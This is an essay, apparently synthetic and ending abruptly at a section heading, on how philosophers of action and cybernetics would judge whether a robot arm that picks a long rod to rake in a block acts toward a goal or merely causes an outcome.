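# When a robot's choice and use of materials counts as goal-directed action

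## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers of action study the difference between what someone does and what merely happens, usually in humans. Biologists have asked a related question about animals that use sticks and stones, and it also applies to robots that pick up and use objects. When a robot selects an object and gets a useful result with it, did the robot act in pursuit of a goal, or did a chain of causes just happen to produce that result?

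A simple case illustrates most of the difficulty. A block lies beyond a robot arm's reach, but the arm can reach a long stiff rod, a short rod, a rope and a strip of sponge. Only the long rod will work, because the short rod doesn't reach the block and the rope and sponge give way when pressed against it. The arm picks up the long rod, places its far end behind the block and pulls the block in.

Now suppose that the arm is idle and the same rod lies on a shelf above the far side of the bench. A door slams, the rod rolls off, and its end hits the back of the block, knocking it to the same place as before, where the arm could pick it up. The rod's stiff end also pushes the same face of the block in the same direction, so a film showing only the block and the tip of the rod might look much the same in both cases.

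The difference seems to lie outside that frame. The arm took one of four objects, and that object had the length and stiffness the task needed. If the block had been further to the left, the arm would presumably have swung further to the left, whereas the falling rod would have missed. The arm also seems to have used the rod to get the block, while nothing used the falling rod. These are still guesses, because an arm would look the same if it were replaying a recorded movement and gripping whatever lay in the slot where a technician always puts the long rod.

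Human cases also show this pattern. The course notes *The Problem of Action* describe someone who trips and falls down a flight of stairs. Buster sees how much sympathy the fall earns and expertly throws himself down the stairs too. His fall looks like an accident, but it is an action. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the general question with a simpler example: whenever I raise my arm, it also goes up, so what remains of the raising once we take away the going up? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a common reading takes him to be asking what extra ingredient a raised arm has that a merely rising arm lacks. Several philosophers reject the search for one because they doubt that action breaks down into simpler parts. An engineer can open a robot and look for such an ingredient. She will find motor commands, camera images and perhaps a number for the distance between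 gripper and block, but she still needs some account of action before she can say which of these would matter.

### The basic terms

Both rods *cause* the block to move, so causation alone does not separate the cases. *Behaviour* is narrower, covering only movement that a system's own workings produce. The arm behaves when it reaches for the rod, but not when a technician drags it across the bench. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a human version, in which I raise my arm to get a book from a high shelf, or my arm rises because someone lifts my wrist or a muscle goes into spasm. My own body produces the spasm, but it is still not my action. The machine's equivalent would be a power surge that jerked the robot arm so that the rod in its gripper happened to sweep the block inwards.

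*Goal-directed behaviour* is organised to bring about a certain result and adjusts when circumstances change. *Intentional action* must also be explained by the agent's own reasons, which are usually beliefs, desires and intentions. Calling the raking intentional means claiming that the arm raked because it wanted the block and believed that the long rod would reach it. Someone can accept that the raking was goal-directed and still think it unjustified to say that the arm wanted or believed anything.

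The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action describes three grades of activity. A fire is active when it burns a log. Ants that build a nest, or a cat that stalks a bird, act in a sense in which the fire does not. A person who knits a sweater or protests an injustice does so intentionally, and a long tradition sees in such actions the exercise of reason. The falling rod is active only in the way the fire is. A large part of the question is whether the same is true of the arm or whether it acts in the sense that the ants do. Showing that it acts intentionally, as the knitter does, would take much more argument.

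Ferrero, in *Action*, lists some of the few points about action that are beyond dispute: an action has a goal, it changes something in the world, and it originates in its agent, who has some direct and immediate control over it. The falling rod only changes something in the world. The arm has a better claim to originating its movement, since its own controller and motors drive it. Ferrero adds that the agent's control need not be exclusive or ultimate, so the programmer's role does not immediately rule out the arm as an agent. A single successful trial shows very little about whether the arm has a goal. Aristotle distinguished making, which succeeds if the product comes about, from action proper, such as keeping a promise, which succeeds only if one does the thing itself well. He noted that making can succeed by luck. Fetching a block can too, so the block's arrival is weak evidence of how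 it got there.

A *tool* is, roughly, an external object that an agent uses to change something else or to learn about it, though researchers dispute the exact definition. A *material* is a substance or part that an agent chooses in order to work it, join it or build with it. If the arm had used the rope to lash the short rod to another stick, the rope, rod and stick would have been materials and the finished rake a tool. *Selection for a property* means choosing an object because it has a property that matters to the task, here length or stiffness. An arm that always takes the leftmost object may pick the right rod without selecting it for either property.

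An object's *role* is its use within a course of action under way, as a means to that action's goal. Its *function* is what it is for, and theories differ on what determines this. Role and function can differ. For example, a rod made to hold up a curtain has the role of a rake while the arm rakes with it. Other things help without having a role. The smooth bench top lets the block slide, but the arm did not use the bench for its smoothness. The smoothness makes a *mere causal contribution*, as does everything the falling rod does.

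### Three uses of the word "agent"

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that makes something happen, such as oxygen when it rusts iron, or a cleaning agent. Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, argue that this use of the word is literal. Richard Taylor had argued that an acid cannot be an agent because it is never up to the acid whether it dissolves a lump of zinc. Alvarez and Hyman reply that the acid is an agent because it has the power to dissolve zinc and uses it, even though it cannot choose whether to do so. The man who drops the zinc into the acid is a different kind of agent, because he can choose whether to act, and choose for a reason.

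Accepting Alvarez and Hyman's account does not settle the case of the rod, because in their sense the arm is an agent whether it pursues a goal or replays a recording, and the falling rod arguably is too. Their account does lead to a better question, which is what kind of agent the arm is. The philosopher Samir Okasha offers a slightly stricter notion. As Moss (2024) describes in *Concepts of Agency*, Okasha arranges concepts of agency between two extremes, and the minimal one covers any source of action whose motive force is internal. This includes the motor-driven arm and a clockwork toy, but excludes the rod that gravity pulls off the shelf.

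Philosophers usually mean something much narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the term normally refers to the performance of intentional actions, a usage that owes most in recent philosophy to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Resistance to this usage has grown. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that anyone who starts from human intentional action will find it hard to say anything positive about more elementary forms of agency. A robot arm, if it is an agent at all, is more likely to have one of these elementary forms. The rod case needs a meaning that excludes the acid but doesn't require an adult's deliberation. In this sense, an agent is a system that acts, as opposed to one in which things merely happen, though accounts differ on what acting requires.

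AI researchers use the word "agent" even more loosely. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) collects definitions that hardly overlap. Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which large language models, the programs behind chatbots, direct their own processes and use of tools. The software firm LangChain requires only that such a model decide the control flow of an application. Neither definition covers a robot arm that runs without a language model, though roboticists have called such machines agents for decades. Bent proposes three minimum requirements: a measurable effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour that involves planning over several steps, and a representation of the environment that the system keeps up to date. The goals may come from outside the system. A factory arm that identifies parts and picks them up from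 predefined locations reaches the lowest level of Bent's scale.

Bent calls what this scale measures "agenticness" to avoid "agency" in the philosophers' sense. This caution is sensible because when we learn that an arm meets the requirements for an AI agent, we learn something about its engineering, but not whether it took the rod for the sake of the block.

Still, the technical label is sometimes meaningful. Engineers commonly call a system an agent if they trained it by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* argues that they are right to. This kind of training is sensitive to an output's later benefits, so the resulting system can exploit how its outputs affect what it encounters next. For example, picking up a rod brings no benefit until the block starts to move. Butlin denies that systems are agents if they learn only by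 supervised learning, in which the trainer supplies the correct output for each example.

Observers also need to be cautious. People readily describe even simple animated objects in terms of beliefs and desires, as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in 1944, and they are very likely to describe a robot arm this way when it reaches past three useless objects for the right one. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports that, at a symposium on agency in May 2026, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi warned against treating behavioural resemblance as evidence of genuine agency. She was speaking of language models, but her warning also applies to the arm, at least when the evidence is a single performance. Whether a longer and better-designed series of trials could provide stronger evidence is a separate question.

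### Responsibility and consciousness

The word "agent" causes some confusion because people take it to imply different things. Facal notes that AI researchers often describe agents without assuming subjectivity or robust moral responsibility, whereas philosophers typically think of agents as members of a moral and political community. It is better not to assume subjectivity or moral responsibility at the start.

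Responsibility and action can each occur without the other. A cat that stalks a bird acts, but nobody holds it responsible. Alvarez and Hyman consider a cook who forgets to take a sauce off the hob. They hold that forgetting is not an action, but allow that people can be answerable for what they let happen even when they performed no action. So if the rake knocks over a flask of solvent, the laboratory may well blame the technician who left it there without settling whether the arm acted.

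Consciousness is harder to set aside, because some philosophers think that agency requires it. Much human action needs no conscious deliberation. A practised driver, for example, steers and brakes without reasoning about it. But this does not show that something with no experience at all could act, and the symposium's speakers disagreed about whether it could. Patricia Gautrin observed that if agency requires subjective experience, even very sophisticated AI systems may fall short of moral agency, and she preferred an account of agency based on what a system can do. Tegan Maharaj pointed out that agency has observable signs, such as long-term planning and flexible behaviour, while consciousness has no widely accepted computational counterpart. That is a good practical reason to treat the two questions separately. One can find out whether the arm's movements depend on where the block is without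 knowing whether the arm experiences anything. A reader who believes that action requires consciousness can accept the findings as findings about goal-directed behaviour without calling that behaviour "action".

### Why animals are useful comparison cases

A person who picks a long rod can explain that the others would not have reached. An animal cannot, so researchers have to infer from its behavior whether it chose a stick for its length. The same is true of most robots. A robot fitted with a language model could produce a similar explanation, but researchers would still have to check whether the explanation had anything to do with what moved the arm.

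Programming also complicates every robot case, because a robot's apparent goal may really be its programmer's. Nobody programmed a squirrel, so we can ask whether its digging in the yard has a goal without also asking whether that goal is somebody else's.

Davidson thought that acting intentionally requires beliefs, that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, and that animals therefore cannot act intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, scepticism about animal agency now has few defenders. That does not settle which internal processes produce the squirrel's behaviour. Kim Sterelny has argued that some behaviour plausibly explained by desires can be explained equally well by drives, which need not involve any representation of what the animal is after. The same question will come up with the arm, whose movements could come from a stored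 description of the block within reach or from a simpler mechanism. The arm is easier to investigate, because the investigator can read its program and repeat the trial with one thing changed.

### The order of the judgement

Four decisions lead from the bench to a verdict, and their order matters because the later ones rely on the earlier.

1. Choose a standard of agency. If goal-directed behaviour is enough, the arm has a fair chance; if the standard demands beliefs and desires, it may fail however well it rakes. Whoever leaves this until after the trial can pick the standard that gives the answer they wanted.
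2. Test for a goal. The block's arrival is compatible with a recorded movement, so the test has to vary the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes in a way that still brings the block in. The rod from the shelf drops out at this point.
3. Establish the object's role. A role is a means to a goal, so there is none to find until the behaviour has a goal. Even then the arm may have taken the long rod for its colour or its position, in which case the rod's stiffness helped without being what the arm chose it for.
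4. Ask whose goal it is. Someone built the arm and someone may have typed in the instruction to fetch the block. A *derived goal* is one that a system has only because a designer or user gave it that goal, and an arm can pass every earlier test while its goal is of this kind.

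## Choosing what to require of an agent

The main proposals range from intentional action to simpler notions of agency. Van Lier notes in *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency* (2023) that scholars have needed these simpler notions to count animals, groups or robots as agents. Whether the arm counts as an agent depends on which proposal is used.

We can't apply any of the proposals until we know how the arm is controlled. Suppose that a camera gives its controller the positions of the block and the four objects. The program stores an estimate of each object's length and stiffness, and a description of the result it must produce, which is that the block is within reach. It works out which object and which movement would produce that result, starts the movement, and corrects it whenever the camera shows the rod drifting off course. We can compare this *planning arm*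 with a *replaying arm* of the same make, which only repeats a recorded movement.

### Acting for a reason

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) identifies intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason for acting. A woman poking a ruler under the sofa can answer that she wants her ring back. If we ask why she is tapping her foot, she may say that she hadn't realised she was, and then the question doesn't apply. If she answers "no particular reason", the question still applies.

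The agent doesn't have to be able to speak. Anscombe ascribed intentions to animals because we can describe an animal as doing one thing in order to do another, as when a cat creeps along in order to catch a bird. The planning arm seems to fit this description, since it grips in order to rake and rakes in order to bring the block in, but the replaying arm seems to fit it too.

In 1963 Donald Davidson described the agent's reason more precisely, as a *pro attitude* (his term for wanting, wishing, feeling obliged and the like) together with a belief that the action would serve it. Brey (2014), in *Structural Ethics*, gives an example in which John drinks milk because he fears that he is dehydrating and believes that milk will quench his thirst, whereas he blinks because sand got into his eyes. Anscombe and Davidson both followed Aristotle in thinking that such a reason can be written as a short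 piece of practical reasoning. For the arm, it would be: the block is to come within reach; pulling it with the long rod would bring it within reach; so pull it with the long rod.

Davidson added that the reason for an action is a cause of it. He argued that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. A man may want to greet a colleague and also want the coffee in the same room, but go in only for the coffee. Both wants fit what he did, but in Davidson's view only the want for coffee caused it. It is hard to see what else "because" could mean when we say he went in because he wanted coffee.

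One movement can also have several descriptions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you turn on a light, which alerts a burglar. On Anscombe's and Davidson's view, this is one action, intentional when described as turning on the light but unintentional when described as alerting the burglar. If the planning arm acts at all, then scratching the bench with the rod is also something it does, though only the raking could be intentional. Anyone judging whether the arm acted intentionally therefore has to say which description they mean.

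Davidson's causal claim faces the problem of *deviant causal chains*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most serious and persistent problem for theories of this kind. A reason can cause the movement it favours without making that movement an action. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of the man he is holding on a rope, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief cause the loosening, but it is not an action he performs.

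In Roderick Chisholm's example, the causal chain goes wrong later. A nephew who intends to kill his uncle for the inheritance drives towards the uncle's house and accidentally kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew acts, since he drives the car, but he doesn't kill his uncle intentionally.

Both faults could occur in the planning arm. Suppose it has gripped the long rod and is computing how to rake, and the computation draws so much current that the supply voltage dips and a joint twitches. The twitch sweeps the rod across the bench and brings the block in. The stored goal and the stored estimate of the rod's length caused the result, much as the climber's thoughts did, but the arm didn't rake. Or suppose the arm is still on its way to the rod when its elbow bumps the bench, and the block slides within reach. The arm was doing something in pursuit of the block, but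 the block came within reach by luck.

Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out the right kind of causal chain, and Alvin Goldman thought that this was a job for empirical science. Christopher Peacocke, among others, has tried anyway. He proposes, roughly, that the movement must depend in detail on what the agent intends, so that a slightly different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. This excludes the twitch, which would have been the same if the block had lain ten centimetres further left. It doesn't by itself exclude every strange case, such as a neurologist who reads my intentions and stimulates my nerves to match. On this proposal, an engineer would look for a stored goal that shapes the course of the movement as well as starting it.

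A robot's behaviour always has some good causal explanation, which is easy to mistake for the robot's own reason. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, separates the reasons why we act from the reasons for which we act. If he misses a lecture because he overslept, the oversleeping explains his absence, but he didn't act on it. He does act on it if he goes to the doctor because he keeps oversleeping. A machine's programming is the structuring cause of its behaviour, and its surroundings provide the triggering cause. Someone who knows both can explain what the robot did and still not know whether it acted in the light of something it took to favour the action, which is Sandis's question.

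A worn joint that makes the arm swing slowly is only a reason why it does so. The rod's length is a less clear case. In the replaying arm, it explains why the block came in, but not why the arm took that rod. In the planning arm, the length enters the calculation that selects the rod and counts in the rod's favour. Butlin has argued that something like this is enough for a system to act for reasons. On this view, a system that learns by reward and chooses its actions using a model of their outcomes represents facts that count in favour of those actions, given its goals.

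Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that this is only a sophisticated form of control, and that philosophers usually require the reasons to belong to the system itself. Without that requirement, calculations in the brain's motor system might count as a person's reasons, even though she can neither reflect on them nor experience them. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in some less sophisticated way.

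If reflection were necessary, most animals would fail along with the arm, which is the usual objection to a standard of intentional action. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that an animal can have reasons of its own without having concepts of them. The animal must be able to try one means, fail, and try another to the same end, and what it perceives must not lead to a single fixed response. The planning arm would show some of this flexibility if it turned to another object when the rod slipped. A follower of Davidson can concede the point about animals and treat intentional action as one important kind of agency among several.

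The falling rod and the replaying arm both fail this standard. The planning arm has a stored goal and stored estimates that together produce and shape its movement, but calling them a desire and a belief requires an argument. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, thinks no current artificial system qualifies, because its representations get their meaning from human developers, whereas real mental states must be about things without such help. This seems too hasty a verdict on the planning arm. A programmer named the variable that holds the block's position, but its value follows the block whatever the name is. Still, tracking a block is much less than having a belief about it, and most philosophers in Davidson's tradition would probably say this arm fails too.

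### Guiding the movement

Causal theories distinguish an action from a mere happening by what came before it. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that the difference lies instead in how the agent is related to the movement while it is going on.

Frankfurt's best-known example is a spider. When it walks across a table, it moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them through the same motions, the legs move, but the spider isn't walking. The lecture notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* stress his claim that the same contrast exists in people, for instance between someone who raises an arm and someone whose arm another person lifts. If the contrast is the same, and if spiders have no intentions or justifying reasons, then the contrast can't consist in having intentions or reasons.

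One reply to this argument, raised in *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, is to ask how we know that spiders have no intentions. Some jumping spiders take a detour to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, which looks a little like planning. But the reply may not help Davidson much, because the contrast also seems to exist in simpler creatures, and few people would ascribe intentions to all of them.

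Frankfurt uses the word *guidance* for what a walking spider has and a spider moved by strings lacks. Roughly, a movement is purposive if something would correct its course when other forces threatened to push it off, even if no correction actually occurs. A driver who coasts downhill, happy with the car's speed and direction, guides the car even if he never touches the brake, because he is ready and able to intervene. An older entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the spider's walking as a low-level kind of active doing.

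*Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents guidance as an alternative to causal theories in general, including those that replace Davidson's belief and desire with a single intention or plan. The climber example shows why this is attractive. He didn't let go, because he wasn't guiding his fingers as they loosened, and we can tell this without tracing what led them to loosen. The twitch in the planning arm was also unguided, since nothing would have corrected it if it had swept the rod the wrong way.

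But a body contains many self-correcting processes that nobody performs. Pupils widen when the light fades and narrow when it returns. Frankfurt therefore required that the agent, and not just some mechanism inside the agent, guide the movement, but he said little about what makes guidance the agent's own. This gap is more obvious in a robot. Each joint of the planning arm has a feedback loop that holds the motor at the commanded angle, and a further loop through the camera keeps the rod on course for the block. The replaying arm also has the joint loops. If someone pushes its elbow, it pushes back and returns to the recorded path, but it will rake an empty patch of bench if the block has moved.

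Tyler Burge's account of *primitive agency* is one way to fill the gap without requiring beliefs. Burge holds, roughly, that an individual acts when the whole individual produces the behaviour through its central capacities for coordination, and the behaviour serves a function for the whole individual. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims by beating its hair-like cilia in a coordinated way. This counts as action even though the paramecium has no beliefs and Burge doesn't think it even perceives anything. The widening of a pupil doesn't count, because only a part of the body does it.

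Burge's account favours the camera loop over the loop in any single joint because the camera loop coordinates the whole arm. But coordination can't be sufficient, because the recording also moves all the joints together. We then have to ask what function the behaviour serves for the arm as a whole. Burge had organisms in mind, and their needs supply such functions. Philosophers who tie agency to self-maintenance would probably not count the arm as an agent, since it doesn't need the block for anything.

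One might also object that "the whole individual" can be read so loosely that no observation could count against the account. This objection has some force for animals, since one biologist may attribute a reflex to the animal and another to a part of it. It matters less for a robot, because an engineer can look up which signals reach which joints.

*The Guidance Theory of Action*, a critical review, argues that Anscombe's approach can account for passive, automatic and habitual actions. If that is right, the coasting driver is no reason to abandon intentional action as the standard for people, though her approach may not cover the spider.

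The planning arm does well by Frankfurt's standard, if we leave aside whether the guidance is really its own. Even in a trial where the rod needed no correction, the arm would have corrected it if it had gone off course. The falling rod guides nothing, and the replaying arm guides its joints along a path but doesn't guide the rod to the block.

### Making sense of the behaviour

Daniel Dennett starts with an observer who takes the *intentional stance* towards something, treating it as having beliefs and goals and predicting that it will do what would be rational given them. He counts anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system. We do better to predict a volcano or the solar system from the laws of physics, and we can expect an alarm clock to ring at seven because its makers designed it to.

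The main argument for the intentional stance is that it lets people predict behavior when other methods are impractical. Someone playing against a chess program can't calculate what its circuits will do, but she can predict its moves by supposing that it wants to capture her queen. Similarly, if an observer assumes that the planning arm wants the block and can tell stiff objects from floppy ones, she can predict what it will do with a fifth object that she has never seen it handle. She doesn't need to know how many motors the arm has.

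The standard objection to the intentional stance is that it counts thermostats as agents. If we say that a thermostat "wants" the room at twenty degrees and "believes" it is at eighteen, we correctly predict every time that it will turn on the heating. Dennett was willing to accept this. He thought that thermostats and people differ in how rich their connections to the world are, and that there is no definite point at which real belief begins.

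A stricter reply is that ascribing goals must add something to our predictions. "It closes the switch below twenty degrees" already predicts everything a thermostat does. Dung excludes pocket calculators on similar grounds, since saying that a calculator has the goal of calculating correctly adds nothing. But he explains this by saying that a calculator has no state that it continuously seeks out or maintains. A thermostat does have such a state, so it may pass that test, though only to the lowest degree. It seems better to admit that this standard has a low and blurry threshold than to claim that thermostats clearly fall below it.

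List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, accepts the intentional stance as a source of evidence but not as a definition. He requires an intentional agent to meet three conditions:

- It has representational states, which encode how things are.
- It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be.
- It can interact with its environment on the basis of these states, so as to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs.

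His example is someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. If we can successfully interpret a thing as an agent, that is good evidence that it meets the conditions for agency, but it is an agent because it meets them.

List supports this realism with an argument about firms and states. If we can't explain what something does without ascribing a property to it, we are provisionally justified in thinking it really has that property, as we are in thinking gravity is real. List (2024) takes a similar approach to machines in *Can AI systems have free will?*, asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent.

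Dennett's criterion and List's definition differ over a hypothetical third arm. Its memory contains a table, worked out in advance, that lists a movement for every position of the block and every set of objects on the bench. Nothing in the arm encodes that the block should be within reach or that the long rod is stiff. It rakes as well as the planning arm, and an observer can predict it just as well by assuming it wants the block. Dennett's criterion therefore gives no obvious reason to treat the two arms differently, but List's definition does, because the table arm seems to have no motivational state. A defender of Dennett can answer that nobody could build such a table for a world as varied as ours. That is true, but someone could perhaps build one for a bench with four objects on it.

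The planning arm probably meets both Dennett's and List's standards. It has an estimate of how things are and a description of how they should be, and it moves based on both. List's standard is much easier to meet than Davidson's because it doesn't require language or the concept of belief. But List gives a robotic floor cleaner and a pre-programmed factory robot as examples of systems with limited capacities, and suggests that some weaker systems might be best viewed as advanced tools.

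### Degrees instead of a threshold

The thermostat example suggests that it may be a mistake to look for a single threshold. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) holds that an AI system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals. Ward treats this as essentially equivalent to the system adapting robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. A chess program adapts well, but only at chess. On this view, an arm that can rake on one bench under one lamp would have less agency than an arm that could also fetch a toy from under a sofa. Formal measures of goal-directedness are meant to quantify such differences.

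Longin thinks Davidson's notion of agency is too narrow because it excludes every artificial system. He also rejects the broad notion of Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, which requires only that a system be distinct from its surroundings, be the source of changes in them, and regulate those changes by some norm or goal. They doubted that machines meet even these conditions, but Longin argues that all AI systems do. Neither notion, then, separates a humanoid robot from a diagnostic program. Longin therefore proposes a scale with discrete steps, with the broad notion at the bottom, the narrow one at the top, and further sets of criteria in between.

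As a middle step, he suggests the *minimal theory of mind*, which psychologists use to explain how young children and apes keep track of others' goals without ascribing full beliefs to them. An agent of this kind links the movements it observes to goals. It must encounter an object before it can act on it, and it registers where the object is and then acts as if the object were still there. The registering requirement suits the rod case well, because if someone hides the block behind a screen and quietly moves it, an arm that registers positions will rake at the old place. The requirement to track other agents' goals suits it much less. A woman fishing for her ring has nobody else's goals to track, and it is hard to see why her reaching should depend on whether she could track them, so this middle step seems to measure social understanding.

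Dung replaces the ladder with five separate dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness.* At the minimal level, there are states that the system seeks in many kinds of situation and maintains when something disturbs them. At the high level, it represents how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and picks the action with the best expected result. A creature of habit has learned only which actions tend to pay off.
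- *Autonomy.* A minimally autonomous system starts its own activity. A highly autonomous one also relies on what it has learned and can acquire goals that its designer didn't give it.
- *Efficacy.* This is the ability to change the world without help. It is low if a person supervises and corrects the system, or if the system acts only in a virtual world.
- *Planning.* The minimum is a learned sensitivity to the fact that something can be worth doing for what it later makes possible. Higher levels need coherent plans over long periods.
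- *Intentionality.* This is acting for reasons in the demanding sense, with beliefs and reflection.

Dung doesn't rate the planning arm, but applying his criteria gives roughly these scores for the arm, a household vacuum cleaner that runs on a schedule, and a crow that pokes for grubs with a stick.

| Dimension | Robot vacuum cleaner | Planning arm | Crow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: it finds its way back to the dock around moved furniture | High: it compares the results of possible actions | At least minimal; high if it weighs outcomes and doesn't act only from habit |
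| Autonomy | Minimal: it starts by itself but learns little | None if a person must start every trial | High: it starts by itself and learns throughout its life |
| Efficacy | High: it cleans without help | High if it works alone; low if a technician supervises | High |
| Planning | None if engineers wrote all its rules | None if engineers wrote the planner; at least minimal if the arm learned what leads to what | Probably at least minimal, since Dung credits scrub jays, which are also corvids, with planning |
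| Intentionality | None | None, since it can't reflect on its reasons | Open: Dung allows that intelligent animals may qualify |

Some of these scores are odd. The planning arm may get nothing for planning, because Dung doesn't count hard-wired sensitivity to means and ends, which he thinks is too inflexible. If the engineers had instead trained the arm to do the same calculation, its score would go up, although it would treat the rods no differently. Whether a system's learning history should matter in this way is more a question about whose goal it is pursuing. The efficacy score also changes when a technician starts correcting the arm, and it is strange to think that this makes the arm itself less of an agent. Dung accepts a similar consequence for people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes. He regards them as agents who lack efficacy.

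The profiles still allow some systems to be ranked. On Dung's rule, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. The crow therefore ranks above the vacuum cleaner. The vacuum cleaner and the arm can't be ranked against each other, because the arm scores higher on goal-directedness and the vacuum cleaner scores higher on autonomy. The crow may not outrank the arm either. Dung says it isn't clear how common the high form of goal-directedness is among animals, so the arm could score higher than the crow on that one dimension.

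Dung's profile still leaves a yes-or-no question about whether a system is an agent, but the requirement is low: the system must have minimal goal-directedness. A robot that chose its movements at random would fail, even though it would move by itself and change the world. The vacuum cleaner, the arm and the crow all pass. But Dung uses Dennett's test for minimal goal-directedness, so the dispute about thermostats becomes a dispute about whether they meet the minimum. Longin's ladder has the same difficulty, since someone still has to decide which rung is high enough for the purpose at hand.

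A profile also can't settle the rod case, because it describes what a system is able to do, and the rod case is about what happened on one occasion. The crow has the best overall claim to agency of the three, but it can still knock a stick off a branch by accident, and the planning arm's profile stays the same when its joint twitches.

### What a demanding standard costs

If the arm met a demanding standard, we would learn a great deal, because we could ask what it believed about the rod and explain its choice by its reasons, as we do with people. A demanding standard also makes us less likely to attribute beliefs and desires to something just because it moves in a suggestive way. But we would learn very little from a failure. The planning arm, the replaying arm and the falling rod would probably all fail Davidson's standard, perhaps along with the spider, so the judge could not use it to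 distinguish them. She would also have to decide what it takes to have a belief, which philosophers disagree about.

An undemanding standard lets the judge express those differences, and she can look for the evidence at the bench by moving the block or nudging the rod. Van Lier draws a similar line in laboratories, where a robot arm plays a passive role as long as scientists direct it, and a system plays an active role once it can observe and intervene by itself. The drawback is that readers may take a report that "the arm acted" to mean that the arm understood what it was doing, when the judge found only that it kept the rod on course.

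For the rod case, the best starting point is to require guidance towards a result. The arm must steer the rod so as to bring the block in, and must be ready to correct the rod's course if things change. This requirement is close to the ordinary meaning of goal-directed behaviour. It separates the planning arm from the recording, the twitch and the falling rod, and leaves open whether the arm believes anything. Someone who wants to claim more can also look for List's representational and motivational states, and then for the reflection that Dung describes. The table arm remains a difficult case. If it looks up a new movement whenever the block shifts, it meets the requirement as easily as the planning arm does, and only inspecting its internals will show how it does so.

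## Testing whether behaviour is directed at a goal

When a trial goes smoothly, the robot arm has nothing to correct, so a tester has to set up trials that the arm would fail if it couldn't correct the rod's course. The procedure has four steps.

1. Fix the boundary of the system. For the planning arm, it is natural to include the camera, controller, motors and gripper, and to leave out the bench, the objects and the technician. This matters because a larger system may adjust when a smaller one doesn't. If a technician shifts the replaying arm's base whenever the block moves, the arm and the technician together adjust to the block, but the arm alone does not.
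2. Name a candidate goal as a result that someone can check, such as "the block is within the gripper's reach". Name at least one rival too, such as "the gripper has followed the recorded path".
3. Vary the circumstances so that the candidate and its rivals call for different movements. The tester can move the block before a trial, nudge the rod during one, or put up a partition that leaves no room to swing the long rod.
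4. See whether the behaviour changes in a way that still produces the result. An arm that jerks about at random when someone moves the block has changed its behaviour without adjusting it.

### Feedback

Behavioural tests of purpose owe much to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a short early essay in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The essay proposed studying how an object's output relates to its input while ignoring its internal structure. It called active behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies. A clock doesn't, although someone designed it for a purpose, because its movement has no specific final condition. A gun doesn't either, because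 people can fire it at random as well as at a target.

The torpedo steers by *negative feedback*, using its current distance from the target to correct its course. The planning arm's camera loop works the same way. Rosenblueth and colleagues also described how feedback can go wrong. If a machine following a moving light overcorrects each time, it swings further and further from side to side until it misses. They compared this with patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Each swing is a response to the previous error, so the hand is still being guided, although a tester who looked only at the result might conclude that it wasn't.

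"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but it also counts a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, though the strike is too fast for any signal from the frog to alter it. The two claims are consistent only if signals received before the strike can meet the feedback requirement. A robot arm could work in the same way by photographing the bench once, computing a path and then moving with the camera off. It would miss a block that someone moved after the photograph was taken, but would find one that someone moved between trials. A tester who moved the block only while the arm was moving would wrongly conclude that the arm's behaviour was not directed at a goal.

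In 1950 Richard Taylor, the philosopher who denied that an acid can be an agent, attacked the 1943 essay. He thought it hard to identify the goal of an inanimate thing's behaviour without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The words "may be interpreted" are open to this objection, because somebody could interpret the final condition of a clock that has run down, with its hands in a definite position, as its goal. The essay had itself conceded that its definition was vague. Rosenblueth and Wiener answered Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that he objected to almost everything in the essay.

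In *Teleology*, Tugby reports a more useful argument from that answer, that a machine's goal can differ from its designer's purpose. For example, a complex weapon might end up hunting targets that nobody intended. If it did so from many starting points and despite obstacles, its designer's purpose would be a poor guide to what it would do. This meets part of Taylor's objection, because the evidence for the weapon's goal would come from its behaviour. It also suggests that a definition should mention the starting points and obstacles as well as the final condition.

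### Plasticity and persistence

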